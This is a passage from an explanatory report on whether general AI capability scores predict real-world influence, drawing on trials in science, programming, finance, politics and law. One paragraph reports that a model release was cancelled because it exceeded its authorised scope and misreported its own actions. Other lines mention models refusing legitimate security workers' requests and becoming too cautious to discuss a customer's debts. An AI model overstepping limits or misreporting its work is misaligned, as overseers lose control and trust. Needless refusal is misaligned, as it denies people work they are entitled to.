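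GPT-5.6 Sol also solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, but GPT-6 Astra had some success on them. The next generation might therefore do better at open-ended research too, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. Progress may be slower there, though. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the software immediately checks whether each step is valid, and the model can keep trying until the proof passes. In the AI research task, the agent had to judge for itself whether its evidence was good enough to publish, which was one of its main weaknesses.

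*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, a broader comparison by Song, Lu and colleagues from December 2025, had similar results. It tested leading models on research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The models did consistently worse than on general science benchmarks, and larger models and longer reasoning brought diminishing returns. The best model also changed from project to project, so a single ranking would often have picked the wrong one. Some projects went well even when the models scored low on questions about the steps involved. These models are now old, but the last finding is a reason for caution about predicting discoveries from test scores, because a score averages over all of a model's answers and a project may need only one good idea.

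### Novices in a laboratory

In laboratory work, a person also has to physically carry out the model's advice. Hong and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of practical biology tasks, and the main outcome was whether they completed the core sequence.

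Four people (5.2%) completed it with language models, and five (6.6%) completed it without them. The difference has an approximate 95% interval from −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial rules out a very large benefit but not a doubling of the success rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

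The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and current ones might help more. The trial also compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so it can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more than a lower-scoring one. It does show that a model's written knowledge may help little when a novice must decide what to ask, follow the advice and notice mistakes at the bench. An experienced biologist might benefit much more from the same model.

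### Do better models or more users change science?

Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data.

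AI probably doesn't cause the whole difference in output. Ambitious scientists with large teams may be more likely to use AI and would publish more anyway. The narrowing of topics is harder to explain this way, but it could be partly because researchers who adopted AI already preferred data-rich fields.

The study can't show whether general capability caused any of these effects. Its papers go back to 1980, decades before today's language models, and it counts specialised methods such as image classifiers as AI. Most of those systems, like AlphaFold, have no general capability score. A scientist who uses an image classifier to sort a million microscope images may publish more because the tool suits the task.

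In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues searched about two million preprints for signs of AI-assisted writing. After scientists apparently began using language models, their output rose by about a third to more than a half, depending on the preprint archive. The gains were especially large for researchers who were probably not native English speakers. Polished writing also became a less reliable sign of good research.

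This pattern suggests that help with writing accounts for much of the increase. Any recent language model can correct a paragraph of English, so scientists may get little extra writing help from a model with a higher general score. But Kusumegi and colleagues inferred AI use from the text and did not know which model each author had used, so they could not compare stronger models with weaker ones.

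Wider adoption of AI can change scientific output substantially even if models stay the same. Suppose that using AI raises a scientist's output by 40%. If the share of scientists who use it grows from 10% to 50%, total output rises from 4% to 20% above its level without AI. If a better model instead raises the gain to 60% but only 10% of scientists use it, total output is only 6% above that level. Comparing total output from year to year would not separate the effect of wider adoption from the effect of better models.

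The two studies also differ on whether AI narrows science. Kusumegi and colleagues report that scientists who searched with AI found more diverse earlier work, while Hao and colleagues found a narrower range of research topics. Both can be true, because a scientist may read more widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data. Whether AI narrows science may depend more on what scientists use it for than on how capable it is.

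Wider adoption can't explain the mathematical results, because OpenAI produced its manuscripts with a model that no outside mathematician could use. Most of the advance must have come from a more capable model, more computation or specialised training. A single company can now change which problems a field works on before any of the field's scientists have access to the model.

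## How much do access and deployment decide?

AlphaFold influenced science through its millions of users, and OpenAI's mathematics model did so without any outside the company. For most systems, though, the number of users matters a great deal. A rough formula for a system's total influence is

influence ≈ reach × uptake × effect per use.

Dividing this total by the size of the population gives the average change per member.

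Suppose model A holds a million political conversations and moves each listener's opinion by 12 points on a 100-point scale, for a total of 12 million points. Model B moves each listener by only 9 points but holds 20 million conversations, for a total of 180 million points. Model B has 15 times as much influence, even though it is less persuasive in each conversation.

This example omits uptake because persuasion experiments average over everyone who had a conversation, including people who ignored the argument. If a bank follows one in ten of a model's recommendations, uptake is 0.1, and the effect per use should cover only the recommendations it followed. Otherwise the calculation would reduce the estimate twice for the ignored ones.

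Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log influence ≈ log reach + log uptake + log effect per use.

In base-10 logarithms, model B gains 1.30 from its twentyfold lead in reach and loses 0.12 because it is less persuasive. The term that varies most between systems affects their ranking most.

In a hypothetical market, reach typically varies between models by an assumed factor of 10, and effect per use by a factor of 1.15. The second figure is about the spread among four leading models in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In base-10 logarithms, the standard deviations are 1 for reach and 0.06 for effect. If reach and effect are unrelated and uptake is equal, the correlation between log effect and log influence is only about 0.06. Even a perfect measure of persuasiveness would then be almost useless for finding the model that had changed the most opinions.

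### Where the formula breaks down

The three terms depend on each other. A more capable model may attract more users and earn more trust, so capability can raise all three. Growing reach can also lower the average effect, because the people who benefit most from a tool are often the first to adopt it. When rivals such as opposing campaigns or traders use the same system, their effects can cancel out.

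An average also hides rare uses with very large effects. If a finance ministry uses a model once to draft a pension rule, and the draft changes the pensions of ten million people by $10 each, that single use moves $100 million. If households use another model for a million budgeting chats that save $5 each, those chats move $5 million. Ranking the two models by number of users would wrongly put the second one first.

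The result also depends on what people would have done without the system. The figure of 1.8 million compares model B with no conversation at all, but if model B disappeared, its users might turn to another chatbot. If they all did, and that chatbot argued for the same position with an effect of 8 points, model B's influence relative to it would be one point per conversation, or 200,000 full changes of mind. Increasing the advantage to two points would double this relative influence. Differences in capability therefore matter much more to what a choice between models changes than to which product has changed the most minds.

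### One model, different access

Developers sometimes release one model in several versions, so access varies while the underlying capability stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has safeguards that support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use it, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

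The previous pair was Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A biologist whose question triggered them got an answer from Opus 4.8, however high Fable 5's own score was. An investor or a campaign writer would rarely have noticed a difference. One index score can therefore describe a product well in finance and politics but overstate its capability in parts of science.

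OpenAI tightened restrictions around GPT-6 Astra because of the model's greater capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines that level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

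OpenAI launched Astra later that month, but only a handful of partners were to get its most advanced cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). If developers routinely restrict access this way, the most capable models could reach the fewest users in the fields where they are most dangerous. But a model with few users can still have a lot of influence. If one of those partners maintains software that millions of people use, finding and repairing a single flaw could protect them all.

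OpenAI has also made an existing model more useful by loosening its restrictions. In August it offered vetted security workers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Leading models had frequently refused requests from many of these workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A model has no effect on a legitimate task it refuses to do, so a version that refuses less often can have more influence without being more capable.

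OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed in late September that it had dropped the release and gave no new date. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, explains that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done.

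The problem was the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous skill, and a capability index does not measure honesty or respect for limits. A forecaster who expected the model's influence to match its score would have been wrong about its influence outside the company. By October, outsiders could use GPT-6.1 Sol, a different model with the same version number, and Fayaz and colleagues included it in their trading experiment.

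### Who uses the models, and which ones

Even when a model is on general sale, some groups use it far more than others. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment. Workers in transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented. Other companies' chatbots may have a different mix of users, since Claude is particularly popular with programmers. But a programmer and a builder can buy the same model with the same score, so the difference in use must come from their tasks, tools and habits.

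Differences between countries are also large. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude's consumer use in one week of November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic reveals where India's AI users are* (2026). Anthropic reported in January that income per person explains much of the difference in adoption between countries. Within the United States, states with more computing professionals use Claude more.

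Anthropic's figures, a rough check within one company, suggest that people do not always use the most capable model. Opus, its line of highly capable models, served 54% of sessions in the coding agent Claude Code, but only 10% of conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Price, usage limits and default settings may explain the lower share better than ignorance of benchmark scores, and a cheaper model is good enough for many questions.

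The product around a model also affects how much people delegate to it. Anthropic rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much the user left to Claude's judgement. Claude Code conversations averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had one human prompt.

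Claude Code's more frequent use of Opus doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations that ran on Sonnet, a less expensive line of models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the underlying model. That may be right, but people who choose a coding agent may already be more willing to delegate. Delegation can lead to influence but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent left alone may produce something nobody needs.

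A bank's rules on automatic orders, a voter's lack of interest in chatting with a model, or a scientist's habits can limit a model's influence. Programming offers better data than finance, politics or science on how much influence a model has despite such barriers, because developers leave a public record of nearly every step of their work.

### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a task alone.

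Demirer and colleagues couldn't assign AI programming tools at random, so they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks. People often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, which could make it look more effective than it is. To check for this, they applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect. They found a 23% effect for Docker, a non-AI programming tool that may itself raise productivity.

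With all three generations of tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install). The table shows how the gain shrank for each of the first two generations. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for review.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
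|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Some of the extra code may just be wordier, but that can't explain why the gain keeps shrinking between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as testing or review, and one is a poor substitute for the other. A standard formula of this kind, with the values they estimated from autocomplete, is

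*y* = (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25*h*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the output of the previous stage, *h* is human work and *y* is the result, all relative to their levels before AI. Suppose *h* stays at 1 while the supply of code becomes unlimited. The number of files that developers work on then rises by only 59%. After four more stages (commits, pull requests, projects and releases), the gain is below 10%.

Releases rose 20% with agents, which is more than that limit. Demirer and colleagues think agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, and that the gap may narrow as models take over more of the work. A more capable model can therefore add a lot if it removes the next bottleneck, but very little if it only improves at a stage that no longer limits output. They acknowledge that the formula, which assumes every stage works the same way, is highly simplified.

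The gains shrink further when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but less or hardly at all on the other two. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

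*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap between use and output with a different method, a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python code, which it applied to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues found a far larger increase of 180%, partly because their figure covers only adopters and includes later, more powerful agents. Still, the fact that AI writes nearly a third of the code doesn't mean that a third of the output depends on it, because people would have written most of that code themselves.

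Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. Software may be one of the easier fields to speed up, since a programmer can test a change in seconds and publish it without anyone's permission. A drug candidate has to go through years of trials, so proposing candidates much faster could have even less effect on the number of approved drugs.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

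European law treats capability and reach as separate reasons to regulate a model. A model can enter the AI Act's "systemic risk" category by exceeding a threshold for training computation. The European Commission can also decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026).

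Annex XIII lists both benchmark results and measures of use, such as the threshold of 10,000 registered business users. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also lists the size and quality of the training data, the number of end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. It describes the relevant impact as "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Commission assesses these criteria as a whole instead of combining them in a formula.

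A model can therefore fall into the Act's category through either capability or reach, while the formula for influence multiplies the two. A model trained with enormous computation but without users has no influence on the public, yet it can still qualify. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, because a developer can release a finished model to millions of people within days. The Commission can also designate a widely used model of modest capability, such as the politically biased chatbot that Röttger and colleagues describe.

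The number of business users is an imperfect measure of reach, since one user may be a sole trader and another a bank with millions of customers. Recital 111 states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk, and allows them to take user numbers into account. Training computation alone is unlikely to predict influence well, because it leaves out the number of users.

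### Is access only a delay?

Someone who trusts general scores could accept all of this and still argue that capability drives adoption. People switch to tools that work better, companies drop restrictions once they have adequate safeguards, and poorer countries catch up. Access would then affect when a capable model gains influence, but not how much it eventually has.

The spread of coding agents supports the first part of this reply, because it shows that adoption can be very fast once a tool is useful. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents, only months after such tools became common. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found widespread use in a later sample of newly created projects. But developers got better models and a new kind of product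 at about the same time, so we can't tell from the rapid adoption which of the two they wanted.

Demirer and colleagues come closer to separating them. They tracked only people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, as Anthropic replaced the underlying model. The tool's effect on commits stabilized under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete tool, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of the coding tool Cursor, where users sent agents 44% more messages each week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

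This is good evidence that a better model can increase use and activity among people who already have access. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have improved the Claude Code software in the same months. The jump was also measured in commits, which overstate the effect on finished software. Capability may well have driven adoption here, but neither capability nor adoption has yet increased the use of new apps.

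The evidence is mixed on whether restrictions only delay public access. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the general public in June 2026, which fits the idea of a delay, but it kept special safeguards on biology and cybersecurity in that model and its successor. If each new generation brings new dangerous abilities, some restrictions will always be in place, even if each one is temporary.

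Countries and regions also catch up more slowly than new models come out. Anthropic estimated in January that use per person could become equal across US states in two to five years if the trend continued, while use around the world remained uneven. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5. At that pace, Anthropic would release about eight more models in two years, so a state two years behind would not catch up before any one of them was replaced. The reply may therefore be right about AI as a whole over a decade but wrong about which of this year's models has the most influence.

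The timing of access can also determine who benefits. A trader who gets a better model after everyone else has no advantage left, and a laboratory that gets one a year late may find that a rival has already published. A campaign that gets a persuasive model the week after an election is too late to influence the vote, and the delay may have permanently changed the result.

If capability does drive adoption, a general score could predict influence well even if it hardly predicts effect per use. Suppose a ten-point rise in the index score doubles a model's users and raises its effect per use by 15%. Its influence then grows by a factor of 2.3, and on a log scale the extra users account for about five-sixths of that growth. The forecast would depend mainly on how people choose models, so a price rise, a new default setting or an export ban could make it wrong even if the index still measured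 capability perfectly.

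## How could the claim be tested against real outcomes?

To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more users, researchers have to control who gets which model. The persuasion experiments did this, but they related opinions to training compute, not to a capability index. An experiment on office work comes closer to a full test, because it measured both the models' own answers and the work people produced with them.

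Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results on a scale up to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. On analytical tasks, answers from the models alone scored half a point higher with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used. Merali suggests that users bring very good answers down towards their own level, which would probably have reduced their pay.

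Newer models did improve speed, cutting the time per task by about 8% for each additional year in release date. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in compute raised speed by 12.3% and grades by 0.18 standard deviations. A general score may therefore predict one outcome in a domain but not another, so researchers have to choose the outcome before they run a test.

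### A trial with savings customers

Household saving would be a practical place to start in finance, because interest is much less noisy than trading returns. A large bank could offer an AI adviser in its app to customers who keep more than $5,000 in an account that pays almost nothing, and randomly choose which model runs the adviser for each customer. The study could then measure the interest each customer earns over the next 12 months, after fees. A comparison group of similar customers without an adviser would show whether any of the models helps.

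The researchers would write all this down before seeing any results, along with the findings that would count against the general score. For example, *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies, set all but one of its criteria before the benchmark was run. These included a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between the models' results on the benchmark and on real changes.

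The bank would test, say, twelve models released within three months of each other, so that release date hardly matters. Each model would get the same instructions, tools and customer data. The general score would come from benchmarks with no financial content, and its weights would be estimated from models outside the trial. A separate domain test would consist of savings questions with known answers.

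Everyone in the trial would count towards the result, including customers who never open the adviser. Leaving them out would hide a model's failure to attract users. It would also make the groups less comparable, because different models might attract different kinds of customers.

The bank needs enough customers per model to average out the differences between individual customers. Suppose the standard deviation of interest is $300 between customers, while that of the models' true average effects is only $10. With 3,600 customers per model, the standard error of each average is $5. The reliability of the averages is then 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8, so even a perfect predictor of the true effects could explain only 80% of the variance in the observed averages.

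### What would each further measure add?

The analyst would compare three formulas for predicting a model's average result *Y*:

1. *Y* = *a* + *b*₁*G*
2. *Y* = *a* + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂*D*
3. *Y* = *a* + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*R* + *b*₄*U*

*G* is the general score and *D* is the domain test score. *R* (reach) is the share of customers who open the adviser in the first month, and *U* (uptake) is the share of its recommendations they follow in that month. The weights are estimated separately for each formula. Reach and uptake cover only the first month because, over the whole year, they would partly describe the result instead of predicting it.

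The analyst would fit the formulas with all of one developer's models left out, then predict the results of those models. Without this step, the longest formula would look better than it is. A formula with four useless predictors, fitted to twelve models, would appear to explain 36% of the variance on average.

The rise in explained variance from the first formula to the second is the domain test's incremental validity. It can be large even when the two scores agree closely. If general and domain scores correlate at 0.88, roughly the figure implied by Zhu's best-known comparison, and correlate with the outcome at 0.5 and 0.6, then adding the domain test explains a further

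(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.88)² / (1 − 0.88²) = 11%

of the variance. The total rises from 25% to 36%. A high correlation between general and professional benchmarks therefore doesn't make the professional ones redundant.

The table shows four invented patterns of results for held-out models.

| General score | Plus domain test | Plus reach and uptake | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 75% | 76% | The general score works as a stand-in at this bank |
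| 30% | 62% | 66% | The bank also needs the savings test |
| 30% | 33% | 70% | Results depend mostly on whether customers use the advice |
| 2% | 3% | 4% | None of these measures is useful for choosing a model |

In the two middle rows, the general score fails as a replacement but could still help to rank models. If a score explains 30% of the variance in results, and scores and results follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two models would have the better result about 68% of the time. A bank with no time for a trial might reasonably choose a model this way.

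Even the first row would leave out part of a model's influence, because the bank gives every model the same access to customers. In a second phase, many banks could choose their own models while researchers record how many households each model reaches.

### How many models are enough?

Recruiting more customers makes each model's average more precise, but it doesn't add any models. To detect a correlation *r* between scores and results with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs approximately

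*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3

independent models. For a correlation of 0.3, that is 85. For 0.5 it is 29, and for 0.7 it is 14. Twelve models are therefore too few to detect anything but a very strong link reliably. Merali's experiment had hundreds of participants but only 13 models, so the flat line for quality could easily hide a modest slope.

Variants of one model don't count as separate cases. If a study includes four variants from each family with nearly the same general score, and the remaining differences in their results correlate at 0.5 within a family, the required number grows by a factor of

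1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5.

The study would then need 213 variants from more than 50 families. Few markets have that many serious developers, let alone within three months.

One remedy is to repeat the trial with each new set of models and compare each model only with others from its own round. Eight quarterly rounds of twelve models would provide about the required number of models in two years, with roughly 350,000 customers. Successive models from one developer would still share data and methods, so the number of independent cases would be smaller. Repeated runs, which reduced the effect of luck in the trading experiments, don't solve this problem either.

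Staggered releases could provide further cases more easily. Suppose a bank upgrades its adviser in the north in March and in the south in September. If average monthly interest rises by $3 in the north and $2 in the south between February and August, the estimated effect of the upgrade is $1. This assumes interest would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, which the bank can partly check with data from before March. The rest of the app must also stay the same. Claude Code's move to Opus 4.5 had no such comparison group.

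Each upgrade counts as one case, however many customers it affects. A single case can't show whether larger gains in the general score bring larger gains in interest. To test this, researchers would need data on many upgrades, including disappointing ones whose results a company might prefer not to publish.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long replaced slow outcomes with quicker ones. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because it would take years to learn whether patients live longer. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes a surrogate endpoint as a measure intended to substitute for how a patient feels, functions or survives.

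In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*),

where *Y* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, since otherwise a useless treatment and an irrelevant measure would satisfy the equation.

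For an AI model, the general score can serve as the surrogate and a change in post-training as the treatment. A developer might give the bank two versions of one model with identical general scores, the second trained to end its advice with an offer to open the right transfer form. If customers assigned to the second version earn $15 more, the general score fails Prentice's criterion, because knowing the version improves the prediction of their earnings. The small Llama model that became more persuasive with a reward model is close to such a case, although the reward model was used while it was answering, not in training.

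A measure that fails this test may still be a useful surrogate, though not a perfect one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A buyer can tolerate some exceptions if a higher score usually brings a better result.

For decisions about upgrades, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proposes requiring instead that changes in the test score predict changes in the real outcome across many comparable upgrades. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that a test score can meet this requirement without meeting Prentice's criterion, and vice versa. For example, better answers might raise savings at one bank but lower them at another, where customers find the longer explanations off-putting. At each bank, the upgrade could affect savings entirely through the quality of the answers,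 yet a third bank could not predict from a gain in quality whether its customers would save more or less.

Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence for surrogates that fits this requirement. The weakest evidence is a plausible mechanism, and the next level is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome in observational data. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials in which treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. A correlation between a capability index and observed profits would only be evidence of the middle level, but the repeated bank trials could provide the strongest kind.

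They also report that IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. *RehearsalBench* found a rank correlation of 0.92 with twelve models and 33 changes, but it would fall short of this standard because its interval started at 0.50. By the usual approximation, a study that observed a correlation of 0.9 would need 86 independent cases to reach IQWiG's threshold.

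Institutions can rely on weak surrogates for a long time. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the US Food and Drug Administration based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. The review found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of them, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%. Another review found that trials with surrogate endpoints reported treatment effects 28% to 48% larger than trials with final outcomes did. A buyer who judges AI upgrades by benchmark gains alone could similarly overestimate their benefits.

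A surrogate can also fail because a treatment affects the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't capture. For example, a drug may shrink tumours but damage the heart. Similarly, a model may gain ten points on an index but become too cautious to discuss a customer's debts.

Schultzberg's example shows that precise measurement doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly headlines told readers what they would get, and Schultzberg compared the ratings with clicks in 183 randomised headline tests. After correction for noise, differences in the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variance in the effects on clicks. The fitted rule would have approved a new headline without a trial only if its rating rose by 134 points, on a scale that ends at 100.

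Even a good surrogate needs continued checks. A company that trusts its test scores may stop running trials, and then it can't tell if higher scores stop bringing better results. Schultzberg recommends running trials on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise approve automatically. The savings bank could do the same by randomly giving a few thousand customers the lower-scoring model each year.

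### What a century of testing people suggests

Psychologists have tried for about a century to predict success at work from a general score. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, which would mean ability accounts for 26% of the variance in performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to about 0.31, or 10% of the variance.

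The two estimates differ mainly in how they correct for restricted range. An employer can observe only the performance of people it hired, whose scores may vary less than those of all applicants. This lowers the observed correlation *r*, and a standard correction is

corrected *r* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *u* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36 if applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much, but stays at 0.25 if hiring did not narrow the range. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had often corrected for much more narrowing than had taken place. Critics object that the new estimate now corrects too little and ignores differences in how complex jobs are.

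Researchers who study AI models can avoid this dispute by testing low-scoring models directly. A bank can assign some customers to a low-scoring model, provided its advice is safe, whereas no employer would hire applicants at random to see how the worst of them perform. Researchers still have to decide which range of models matters.

The revision also changed which measure looks best. Structured interviews may predict job performance better than cognitive ability does, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists. In these interviews, employers ask every applicant the same prepared questions, usually about situations in the job. The interviews are more like a domain test than a general one, which is a reason to expect that a good savings test would improve an index's predictions.

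### Who attains positions of influence?

Job performance is closer to effect per use than to influence, since a clerk can do the job very well and still decide very little. Swedish military records give a better idea of who reaches powerful positions, because nearly all men took the same tests at about age 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results of 1.3 million men with their later careers in *Are CEOs born leaders?* About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

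The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability, and fewer than a fifth were in the top 5%. An interview-based score for traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility better predicted who became a chief executive. Adams and colleagues also combined both scores with height. Some men in managerial jobs had a better combination than the median large-company head but did not reach such a position during those years, and there were more than 100 times as many of them as there were large-company heads. Good scores seem to help people a great deal in becoming candidates but have much less effect on who gets the job.

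*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in politics with the same tests. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average cognitive score was 5.1 for the male population, 6.0 for municipal councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background explains only part of their advantage. But if both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a member of parliament would outscore a randomly chosen man only about 72% of the time. In 2011, doctors scored a full point higher than members of parliament, though few doctors are legislators.

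These studies cover only men in one country, and they record who holds an office but not what anyone changed while holding it. They are still a useful warning about AI, because human test scores predict positions of influence well on average but don't explain most individual careers.

The comparison between conscripts and AI models fails in several ways, and some of them favour the general score. Two models may come from the same developer and share most of their training data, unlike two Swedish conscripts, who had different parents, schools and friends. A developer can also train a model for a test, or replace it a few months later, whereas a conscript might run a company thirty years after his test.

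The number of positions differs even more between people and AI models. Sweden's parliament has only 349 seats, so most able people can't get one, and nobody can hold more than one. A single AI model can advise all 349 members at once, as well as the mayors and the companies that lobby them. If they all choose the model with the highest score, a one-point lead could give it nearly all the influence that AI advisers have, even if the second-ranked model's advice is just as good.
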